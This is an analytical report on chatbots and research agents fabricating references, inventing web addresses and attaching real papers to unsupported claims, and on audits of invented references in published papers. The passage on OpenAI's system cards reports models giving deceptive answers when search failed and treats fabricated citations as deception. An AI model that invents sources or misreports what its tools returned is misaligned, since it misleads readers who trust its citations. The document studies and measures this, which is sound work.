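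ChatGPT could search the web automatically, but the team did not control or record whether it did. The students compared seven details of each reference with PubMed.

| Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 195 of 2,736 | 7.1% |
| References correct in all seven details | 1,350 of 2,736 | 49.3% |
| Answers in which every reference was correct | 28 of 350 | 8.0% |

The remaining 1,386 references, or 50.7% of those ChatGPT gave in this test, had at least one fault, but the fabrication rate was 7%. Treating every faulty reference as fabricated would overstate that rate about sevenfold.

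The majority is narrow. Even if the references were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share with at least one fault would run from about 49% to 53%. The students also counted a missing detail as a fault.

The 7.1% may overstate the share of references that were invented. Bernstein and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if the study did not exist, if PubMed did not list it, or if its PMID belonged to no published study. A real book or guideline outside PubMed would therefore count as fabricated. Only one student checked each reference, so there is no way to estimate how many the students misjudged.

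PMIDs were wrong most often (37%), followed by titles (31%), page numbers (27%) and volumes (26%). Years were wrong in only 7% of the references. The paper describes the typical errors without counting each kind:

- **Titles.** ChatGPT cut them short or blended the titles of two similar studies into one.
- **Authors.** Some lists left out authors, and others included invented names or researchers who had worked on related studies.
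- **PMIDs.** Some were wrong by a single digit, and some led to a different article in the same journal.

As in the open-fracture test, the wrong PMIDs suggest that ChatGPT often wrote the details from memory. It seemed to cite studies with distinctive titles and authors more accurately than studies that resembled others.

The faults were also unevenly spread across answers. A typical answer had eight references. If each had an independent 49.3% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct in about 0.4% of such answers. Shorter answers raise the expected share a little, but the observed 8% is still far more than independent faults would produce.

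At least about a quarter of the answers had no wrong PMIDs, and at least another quarter had five or more. That is the pattern to expect if ChatGPT searched the web for some questions and answered others from memory. Differences between topics could also explain it, since none of the answers about children's hips had a fully correct reference list.

The fabrication rate does not show progress over older models. McCavitt and colleagues earlier tested GPT-4o mini on hip fractures alone and found a rate of 7.9%. Bernstein and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because the prompts, accounts and search conditions differed. ChatGPT also did not display which exact model version answered each question.

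### Fabrication in longer lists

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 for ten references at a time and found no fabricated ones. They asked four questions about a type of pacemaker treatment for heart failure, each worded four ways, using the free version of ChatGPT with web search available. The tests ran between August 2025 and January 2026.

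ChatGPT supplied 154 references that met the study's date limits, and the team traced all of them to real sources. If the references were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true fabrication rate of up to about 2%. The team corrected small errors in titles, authors and DOIs without reporting how many there were, so the share of references with any fault is unknown.

The team then asked for longer lists. For each question they had a published systematic review, and they requested as many clinical studies as the review included. Ten of the 59 references (17%) were fabricated, all of them after the 11th in their list. The positions make the result more striking than the average:

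| Question | References requested | After the 11th | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, broad | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Established, specific | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Emerging, broad | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Emerging, specific | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 59 | 15 | 10 |

Two-thirds of the references after the 11th were fabricated, including nine of the last 11 in the longest list. Di Febo and colleagues suggest that fabrication begins when a request exceeds the available evidence. That cannot be quite right, because the published review on the same question found 22 suitable studies. ChatGPT more probably ran out of studies it had found or remembered.

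Length may not be the only cause. When the team requested longer lists, it also excluded reviews and asked only for clinical trials and cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time. The team ran each prompt once, and a single answer contained nine of the ten fabricated references.

The paper also reports that ChatGPT found 34 articles that the reviews had not included. That total apparently includes the ten references that do not exist, because 25 of the 59 references matched the reviews, which leaves 34.

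Librarians saw a similar pattern when they repeatedly asked chatbots for more articles. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), seven librarians asked Microsoft's Copilot about a method of checking that patients understand their discharge instructions. Its first answers contained 30 references, all real. The librarians then asked three times for additional articles, and 44 of the next 90 references were fabricated. Copilot was built around Bing search, so the ability to search was evidently not enough to prevent fabrication.

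That paper came out on 1 October 2026, but the librarians ran the test in August and September 2024, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT search. Its ChatGPT results, 125 fabricated references out of 177, come from models that were already two years old at publication. In the same test, Perplexity, a chatbot designed to answer from search results, fabricated only 10 of its 334 references.

### Web addresses that probably never existed

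Many systems with search cite web addresses instead of full references. Rao and colleagues, cited earlier for their GPT-4o result, examined addresses from ten systems that had answered the same 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses had probably never existed.

Two of the ten were *deep research agents*, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. The other eight were models with ordinary search. The table shows six of the ten:

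| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The agents apparently invented 10.7% of their addresses on average, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, so that average mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues, who had no access to either system's design, speculate that OpenAI may restrict its agent to addresses it has visited, while Gemini's agent may blend patterns from several pages into an address that looks right.

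As with the GPT-4o result, these are not fabrication rates for references, since a real article may come with an invented address.

To test whether a web address is invented, a program requests the page. If it gets an error or no connection, it checks whether the Wayback Machine ever saved a copy. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the researchers treat the address as invented.

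The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it is counted as invented, which inflates the rate. For Gemini's agent, dead pages with archived copies made up 5.2% of all the addresses. If the archive had saved only half of the real pages that later disappeared, another 5.2% would be real pages it had missed, and the share of invented addresses would fall from 13.3% to about 8%. For OpenAI's agent, the same assumption would account for the entire 3.5%.

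Gaps in the archive probably matter less for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller versions of both. These models together gave about 109 dead addresses, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If many had once been real pages, the archive should have saved at least a few.

The test can also miss invented addresses. Some websites return a working page even for an address that never existed. Many publishers block automated requests, and the researchers did not count a blocked address as dead. They later opened a sample in a real browser and found that nearly all the blocked addresses led to working websites. Most still showed a block or a paywall, though, so this check did not establish that the specific pages existed.

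Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge that missing archive copies make them overcount invented addresses. Because the size of each error is unknown, the true rates could be higher or lower. The team also left three systems out of the range because it suspected that they had not really searched. All of the addresses from those systems were classified as invented.

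### Agents that retrieve papers

Some newer agents rarely invent identifiers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 identifiers in answers to unsolved biomedical questions and found that about 35, or 0.7%, were fabricated. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 each fabricated fewer than one in 200. However, across all the agents, 16% of the real identifiers belonged to the wrong paper.

GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, fabricated 15.3% of its identifiers. Most of the fabricated ones were clinical trial registration numbers, which the model had supplied "based on training knowledge". The width of the reported confidence interval implies that GLM-5.1 gave only about 150 identifiers, yet it accounts for roughly two-thirds of all the fabricated ones. An agent with access to a database can still fabricate references if it writes some of them from memory.

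Software can also easily exaggerate the problem. On the audit's first attempt, the program counted records as missing when the database had only temporarily refused its requests, which inflated the number of fabricated identifiers more than tenfold. Repeating those requests corrected the error.

*BizSage* (2026) reports that an agent for business research fabricated none of its 894 references, while two other research agents fabricated five and two. BizSage's developers ran the comparison, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test. Still, the result is consistent with the low fabrication rate for most of the biomedical agents, and both tests cover systems that routinely retrieve papers.

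### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI publishes a safety document, called a system card, with each major model. The accuracy figures in these documents cover factual claims, not references. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. With search available, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, and 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The figures for the reasoning version of GPT-5 were 4.5% and 4.8%.

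OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with search on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect in each of five areas, including academic essays. More than 1% of its references could still have been fabricated, because an essay may contain many more claims than references.

The same document counts fabricated citations as deception, along with behaviour such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real ChatGPT traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for citations.

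OpenAI has also tested how GPT-5.2 responds when search fails. The browsing tool returned an error on every attempt, and the model gave a deceptive answer 9.1% of the time. This matters for references because readers who see a list of sources may assume the system looked them up.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model fails if it does not admit that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage deception, so the results do not show how often models fail in this way in ChatGPT.

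GPT-6 Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, and it did not measure references separately. No published study appears to have measured how often GPT-6, or the Claude and Gemini models of late 2026, fabricate references with search on.

### How much of the difference comes from search

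To isolate the effect of search, researchers would need to give the same model the same prompts with search on and off, and record whether it searched. Neither Bernstein and colleagues nor Di Febo and colleagues included a condition without search. *GhostCite* compared the two settings, but its search option may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

OpenAI made a closer comparison, though again for factual claims. Its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* show results on three sets of questions. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, search reduced the rate of incorrect claims from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore, which tests short biographies, and from 1.1% to 0.7% and 1.4% to 0.8% on the other two sets. Search helped most where the model was least accurate without it. References are even harder to remember than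 facts about people, so search might help more with them, but these charts cannot establish that.

The evidence on references comes from comparing different studies. With search, fabrication rates were 7% in the orthopaedic test and zero in the short cardiology lists. Without search, the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested gave a fabricated reference in 10% to 98% of their responses. The tasks and counting rules differ too much to calculate the size of the effect. But search very probably reduces fabrication when the model uses what it finds, because it gives the model real papers to copy, and most agents that retrieve papers seldom invent them.

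The benefit for bibliographic details is less clear. In the orthopaedic test, 51% of references had at least one fault, compared with 56% in the Deakin team's study, even though the fabrication rate was about a third as high. These systems apparently find real papers more easily than they reproduce the details. The orthopaedic test also treated missing details more strictly, which could partly explain why its overall fault rate wasn't lower.

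Rao and Callison-Burch tried to separate the effects of search and memory by including papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new for the models to have learned. The models searched for more than 97% of these papers but got 65% of the details right, compared with 93% for highly cited papers. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search.

Their own data suggest that the quality of the search system is another cause, and that it may matter as much as the model for papers too new to remember. GPT-5 got 60% of the details right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 35% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so it should not have remembered papers from either year. The authors attribute the drop to search engines having had less time to index the newest papers. Gemini 3 Flash, which uses Google's search, still got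 83% of the details right for recent papers, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

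## Real references that do not support the claim

Web search helps a model find real papers, but the papers may not say what the answer claims they say. Neither the 2025 experiment that Linardon reports nor the orthopaedic test with search checked for this. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* therefore treats its 49.3% of fully correct references as an upper bound, because a correct reference can still point to a study that is irrelevant or does not support the recommendation.

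*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Readers can answer only the first by looking the source up in a database.

### A real trial with another trial's result

Imagine two published trials of the same therapy app for depression. The trials and their numbers are constructed for illustration.

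| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Waiting list, no treatment | Sessions with a therapist |
| Recovered with the app | 48% | 31% |
| Recovered in the comparison group | 21% | 33% |

A chatbot writes that the app outperformed a therapist, with recovery rates of 48% and 21%, and cites Trial B with every bibliographic detail correct. Trial B compared the app with a therapist but found almost no difference. The percentages come from Trial A, in which the comparison group got no treatment. A clinic that believed the chatbot's claim might replace its therapists with the app.

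A lookup would find that the authors, year, title, journal and DOI all match the database record, but it would not check the sentence that cites the trial. The DOI opens a paper about the app and therapists, as a reader would expect, and a search for the percentages might turn up Trial A and seem to confirm them. The reader would discover the swap only by checking Trial B's results. The University of Sydney warns people who mark student work of a similar problem with quotations. Markers can often spot a non-existent paper quickly, but to check a quotation they have to open the source, search for the wording and sometimes read whole sections.

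In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), Knauer, Greß and colleagues call this kind of swap a "chimera" error. In August 2025 they asked two systems with deep research modes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, to update a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. They counted chimeras together with other wrong data, so there is no separate figure for chimeras. The OpenAI model took the wrong data from a study 15 times and invented 12 studies.

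The team then compared the survival times and other trial results in the drafts with the original publications. Gemini got 20 of 23 right. The o4-mini-high model got 16 of 26, with 11 of 13 right in the first half of its draft and 5 of 13 in the second. But o4-mini-high scored 99.2% when the team gave it one trial name at a time and asked for basic facts and results.

Knauer and colleagues suggest that models lose focus over a long text, though they accept that other technical limits could explain the drop. The contrast is also less stark than it looks. The single-trial score included easy facts such as the journal and year, and half marks for an effect that was off by up to ten percentage points. In the drafts, a result counted as right only if the number and its clinical context matched exactly.

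### Claims that go further than the source

A claim can also misstate its source without getting a number wrong. If a trial found that an app helped adults with mild depression over eight weeks, "the app treats depression" overstates the result, even though the reference leads to the right trial.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a test in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee asked ten models to summarise abstracts and articles from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Across 4,900 summaries, six of the ten models systematically exaggerated the original claims, and inaccurate conclusions appeared in up to 73% of cases. The differences from the original texts were often subtle. The models were given the texts to summarise, so a model can misstate a paper's findings even when it has the right paper.

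Knauer and colleagues saw the same tendency in the lymphoma drafts. Both systems often called modest effects "practice-changing", and Gemini in particular presented results from early trials as standard care.

Human authors misreport sources too. In 2015, Jergas and Baethge combined 28 studies of medical papers and found that the text misrepresented the source in 25.4% of cases. A model's rate of unsupported claims is alarming only as far as it exceeds the rate for careful people, and few tests of chatbots include a human comparison.

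### Medical answers checked statement by statement

The largest of these tests is SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The program pairs the statements in a chatbot's answer with the sources the answer cites, then judges whether each source is relevant and supports the statement. The team used it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs. Doctors assessed the material independently, and their judgements supported the program's.

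Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answers. GPT-4o with web search was among the better performers, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* concludes from these results that working links do not guarantee a supported answer, even from a model that retrieves documents.

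The figures for statements and for whole answers describe the same output, and a headline writer could easily confuse them. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported statement. Just over half of GPT-4o's answers still passed, which is more than would have passed if the unsupported statements were spread at random, so these statements probably cluster in some answers, as bibliographic errors do.

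An unsupported statement may still be true. A chatbot may give correct advice and cite a page that doesn't mention it. The advice doesn't harm the patient, but the patient can't use the page to check it.

A more recent analysis found a lower rate of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that about one claim in nine lacked support from its source, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. But Google's summaries answer all kinds of searches and SourceCheckup used medical questions, so the difference does not show how much the technology has improved.

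### The Deakin group's later study

In *Fluency Without Fidelity* (*Journal of Technology in Behavioral Science*, 2026), Linardon and six colleagues turned to errors in the claims that language models attribute to sources when the models write mental health reviews.

*Citation Reliability in AI Literature Reviews* (2026), a guide from the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes an audit of 333 claims with references in 12 mental health reviews written by ChatGPT-5. This is probably the audit discussed here, since the subject and year match, but the guide doesn't say who conducted it. The counts below are calculated from the guide's percentages.

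| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 145 | 43.5% |
| Major errors | 61 | 18.3% |
| "Fully fabricated" | 66 | 19.8% |
| The rest, presumably minor errors | 61 | 18.3% |

It is unclear what the auditors meant by "fabricated". IntuitionLabs takes it to mean invented references and compares the figure with the 19.9% for GPT-4o. But if the audit is Linardon's, the team was judging claims, so "fabricated" could include invented claims attached to real papers.

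If the 66 references do not exist, the other 267 claims cite real papers, and 61 of those claims (23%) contain major errors. If the 66 papers are real but the claims attributed to them are invented, 127 of the 333 claims (38%) are seriously wrong. The 19.8% and 19.9% figures may therefore measure different faults and be similar only by coincidence.

The share judged fabricated ranged from 4% to 37% across the 12 reviews, similar to the range across GPT-4o's six reviews. The auditors ran no significance tests because the groups they might have compared had at most 21 claims each.

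### Expert answers with poor references

A model can answer a question correctly and still cite a source that does not support the answer. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) tested GPT-5 on 203 questions from an examination for American trainee orthopaedic surgeons. In late August 2025, they entered each question in a new ChatGPT conversation and asked for an answer, brief reasoning and one reference. GPT-5 answered 78.3% correctly, compared with an average of 73% for fifth-year trainees.

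One reviewer, who did not know which answers were right, then looked up 88 of the references and compared them with GPT-5's claims. A hospital library helped find textbooks. The reviewer recorded a reference as fabricated if they could not find it in any search, and as misrepresented if it existed but was off topic or did not directly support the claim.

| GPT-5's answer | In the examination | References checked | Fabricated or misrepresented |
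|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 159 | 44 | 7 (16%) |
| Wrong | 44 | 44 | 22 (50%) |
| All | 203 | 88 | 29 (33%) |

The paper's "one in three" overstates the share of answers with a faulty reference in the whole examination, because half of the checked answers were wrong, compared with 22% of all answers. If the 44 right answers that were checked are typical, about 25 of the 159 right answers had a faulty reference. Adding the 22 wrong answers that had one gives 47 of 203, or about 23%.

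The 33% figure also does not measure how often GPT-5 misused real papers, because Singh and Chandrasekhar combine fabricated and misrepresented references in every result. Either fault could account for most of the 29 cases.

The method itself accounts for part of the gap between right and wrong answers. A sound paper is unlikely to support a wrong answer directly, so a reference to a real, relevant paper could still count as misrepresented. The more worrying result is that seven of the 44 right answers had a faulty reference, although GPT-5's reasoning fully matched the official explanation for 42 of the 44. A trainee who saw a right answer and good reasoning would have little reason to open the source.

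The paper also reports that references to clinical guidelines were the worst, with 5 of 12 faulty. That breakdown deserves little trust because its categories cover all 88 references but contain only 19 faulty ones, ten fewer than in the main result.

### Keeping the faults apart

*Prompt matters* (2024), a test of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition, shows how researchers can avoid pooling the two faults. Two reviewers checked whether each source was the one the chatbot had named and, separately, whether it contained the information:

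| | The information is there | The information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **The source is as cited** | Sound | Unsupported claim |
| **The source is not as cited** | Wrong reference, but the linked page supports the claim | Both are wrong |

In the bottom-left case, which is easy to overlook, a checker who looked only at the reference would reject a claim that the linked page supports.

The two faults have also been confused in reporting on a 2026 preprint by Shin and colleagues. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) warns of "real papers cited for claims they never actually made", but the results it describes don't measure this. Shin's team had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5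 Flash.

About 77% of the problems were PMIDs that opened a different article, which is an identifier error. The title in the same reference may well name the right paper, and that paper may support the claim. Only 0.6% of the problems were pure fabrication, or between 6 and 14 of the 8,050 references. The test is therefore further evidence that models with search seldom invent papers, but it does not measure unsupported claims.

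The team also tried Chain-of-Verification, in which a language model checks the references. On 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 bad ones. Its reported specificity of 98.6% implies about three false alarms among the 208 good ones. These are excellent results for catching wrong PMIDs, but they do not show that the method would detect a swap like the one between the two app trials.

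### How people and programs judge support

Unlike a reference's existence, its support for a claim is a matter of degree, so careful judges can disagree about it. Suppose a review says that the app helps people with depression and cites Trial B, the one with the therapist. A lenient judge would accept the citation because 31% of the app's users recovered. A strict judge would reject it because Trial B had no untreated group to show how many might have recovered anyway.

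IntuitionLabs describes a test in which the share of unsupported references in the same model output ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on how strict the automated judge was. That difference could determine whether a model looks safe or unreliable. Published rates are hard to compare unless each team says what it accepted as support.

When most answers are sound, high agreement between human raters is weak evidence that they recognise the same faults. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, two experts agreed on 90% of answers when looking for contradictions and 80% when looking for factual errors, but both considered most answers free of errors. If two raters each flagged a random tenth of the answers, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), nearly always because neither had flagged the answer.

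Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the study by Knauer and colleagues, kappa was 0.976 when two raters compared facts about single trials with the publications, and 0.75 when a third author rescored whether the drafts had fully, partly or not at all anticipated each change to the guideline. Judging whether a reference supports a claim is more like the second task, because the rater has to decide how much of one text another covers.

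Some researchers require the judging model to point to its evidence. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026) uses 97 randomised trials of mental health programmes, for which human reviewers had already assessed the risk of bias. It scores both whether a model reaches the right judgement and whether that judgement is based on the source document, so readers can see which right answers are backed by evidence.

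## Invented references in published papers and reports

Some references that chatbots invent end up in published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that papers in four large online archives gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. A second audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found only 4,046 in biomedical papers from more than three years. Both audits came out in May 2026 and show a steep rise since 2024. The totals differ mainly because the teams checked different references and counted them differently.

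### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives, dated from January 2020 onwards. Three of the archives hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. arXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences and law. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds the full text of journal articles, and the team took a random tenth of its recent open-access papers.

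A program then looked for the title of each reference, in three steps that Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*:

1. Search for the title in two large open databases, allowing for small differences such as three changed characters. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
2. Use GPT-4o-mini to remove references to news stories, government reports and other non-academic documents, and to correct titles that the software had misread. A second search left 1.54% unmatched.
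3. Search Google Scholar, and accept the reference if Scholar lists the paper itself or if at least three other works cite it.

The threshold of three exists because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has seen only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) describes an invented paper with 43 citations. Zhao's program would have accepted it as real. Tay warns against assuming that a language model invented it, because non-existent references were circulating before such models existed.

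Some references to real papers also fail to match, usually because of formatting errors or because no database lists the paper. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and attributed only that rise to language models. The calculation compares references to the same journals over time, so a shift towards citing obscure journals should not count as a rise.

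The estimated number of invented references in a month is the total number of references multiplied by that rise. For arXiv in August 2025, the rise was 0.39 percentage points and the estimate was 3,353, which implies a total of about 860,000 references.

| Archive | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | About one in | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 260 | 3,353 |
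| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 480 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 50 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number only makes sense if the team scaled it up from the one-tenth sample. It is almost two-thirds of the month's total, so most of the invented references were probably in journal articles. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) mistakenly attributes all the invented references, nearly 150,000, to preprint sites.

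The figure of 146,932 is also partly a projection. The counts end in August 2025, and the team estimated the rest of the year from an exponential curve. Even if the last four months had only matched August, they would have contributed about 51,000, or more than a third of the total.

Subtracting the baseline can't remove every false alarm. A real paper won't match if a chatbot garbles half its title, as happened with Illingworth and Jack's article on poetry, and these errors presumably also became more common after ChatGPT. To test the method, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive. The share that did not exist was broadly what the calculation predicted.

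Other choices lower the estimate. The team excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title, and counted a real title with invented authors as a match. In the PubMed Central sample, they dropped references to any journal that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This rule was meant to exclude obscure foreign-language journals, but it also excludes articles credited to journals that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is very likely a lower bound, which is plausible.

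### Which papers contain them and who gets the credit

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few bad actors cannot explain the trend.

That is true of papers but less clearly true of references. On SSRN, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points. If those papers have reference lists of average length, they contain more than half of SSRN's invented references. The same calculation for arXiv gives about an eighth.

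Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (r = 0.44). Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates than papers by large teams.

Papers with invented references also tended to have less experienced authors. Zhao and colleagues compared each affected paper with an unaffected one from the same month and field, and counted the last-named author's publications from before 2023. Last authors on affected papers had 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the others. The team suggests that language models helped them publish more, although some catching up would have happened anyway, since anyone who started in 2023 had no earlier papers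 to count.

Invented references credit real people. Their listed authors were 22% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher, but the ones who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male first name. This fits how a model builds a reference, since prominent researchers' names appear more often in its training text.

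The real references in affected papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If many of these came from a chatbot too, the effect on who receives credit could be much larger than that of the invented references alone.

### What moderators and reviewers catch

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the site. They do not carry out peer review, and they may look no further than the title and abstract. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had access to 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through.

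Journals did not catch many of the invented references either. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure may overstate the share that peer review misses, because it covers only preprints that a journal accepted. Of 9,245 preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had been published by December 2025, and reviewers may have turned down some of the others because of their references.

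The most influential tenth of journals had the lowest rates and the least influential tenth had the highest, but there was no steady trend in between. Leading conferences have the same problem. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) describes GPTZero's report of more than 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted. GPTZero makes software for detecting AI-written text.

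### The Lancet audit of biomedical papers

The *Lancet* audit covers open-access papers in PubMed Central from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit drew on about 2.5 million papers with 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PMID and excluded the other 23%.

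*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how the review checked references. Software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared the two. If they did not match and further filters found no innocent explanation, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated, while a real paper with the wrong identifier counted as an error.

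The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose about sixfold to one in 458 in 2025, and reached one in 277 among papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026. News reports also give a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. That must be the number of fabricated references, not the number of papers containing them, since one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

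Of the affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Each fake fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and other types of paper had 10.6. The higher rate in reviews is worrying because doctors often rely on them to summarise the evidence.

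Invented references may also come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, though these may use chatbots too. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references between them. The team considers this pattern consistent with a paper mill.

Both audits found that the sharp rise began in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. The *Lancet* team points to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. This delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which appear much sooner. They suggest that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which made it easier to generate references automatically, but neither audit tested this.

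### Why the two audits differ

The gap is large even for similar papers and dates. In the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper on average, so about one in 7,700 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at one in 370 in August 2025, about 20 times as high.

The PMID requirement probably explains much of this. A paper that does not exist has no PMID, so a reference to it can have one only if a person or software attached another paper's number. Most fabricated references should therefore be among the 23% of references that the *Lancet* team excluded. A reader's comment below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) makes a similar point and suggests that publishers' matching software attached many of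 the wrong numbers.

The studies also differed in their standard of proof. The *Lancet* team had to establish that each reference was fabricated, and its filters removed doubtful cases. In a validation sample, 91% of the references it classified as fabricated were. *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) notes that the validation did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. Zhao and colleagues did not have to decide whether each reference was fabricated. They estimated the total from the rise in unmatched references, which includes cases that even a careful checker could not prove were fabricated.

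The *Lancet* total is best read as a minimum, and the true share of affected papers in early 2026 was probably well above one in 277. Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the real number, but an editor cannot use it to identify which references to remove.

### Why published rates are far below those in chatbot tests

Even Zhao's highest rate, 1.91% for SSRN, is far below the rates for models answering from memory, which start at about 10%. This is partly because people still find most references themselves or copy them from earlier papers. Authors who use a chatbot also remove some of the references it invents, and many now use one with web search, which invents fewer. The audits' counts are also conservative.

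A rough formula shows how these factors combine:

published rate = share of references taken from a model × fabrication rate × share of fabricated references that authors miss

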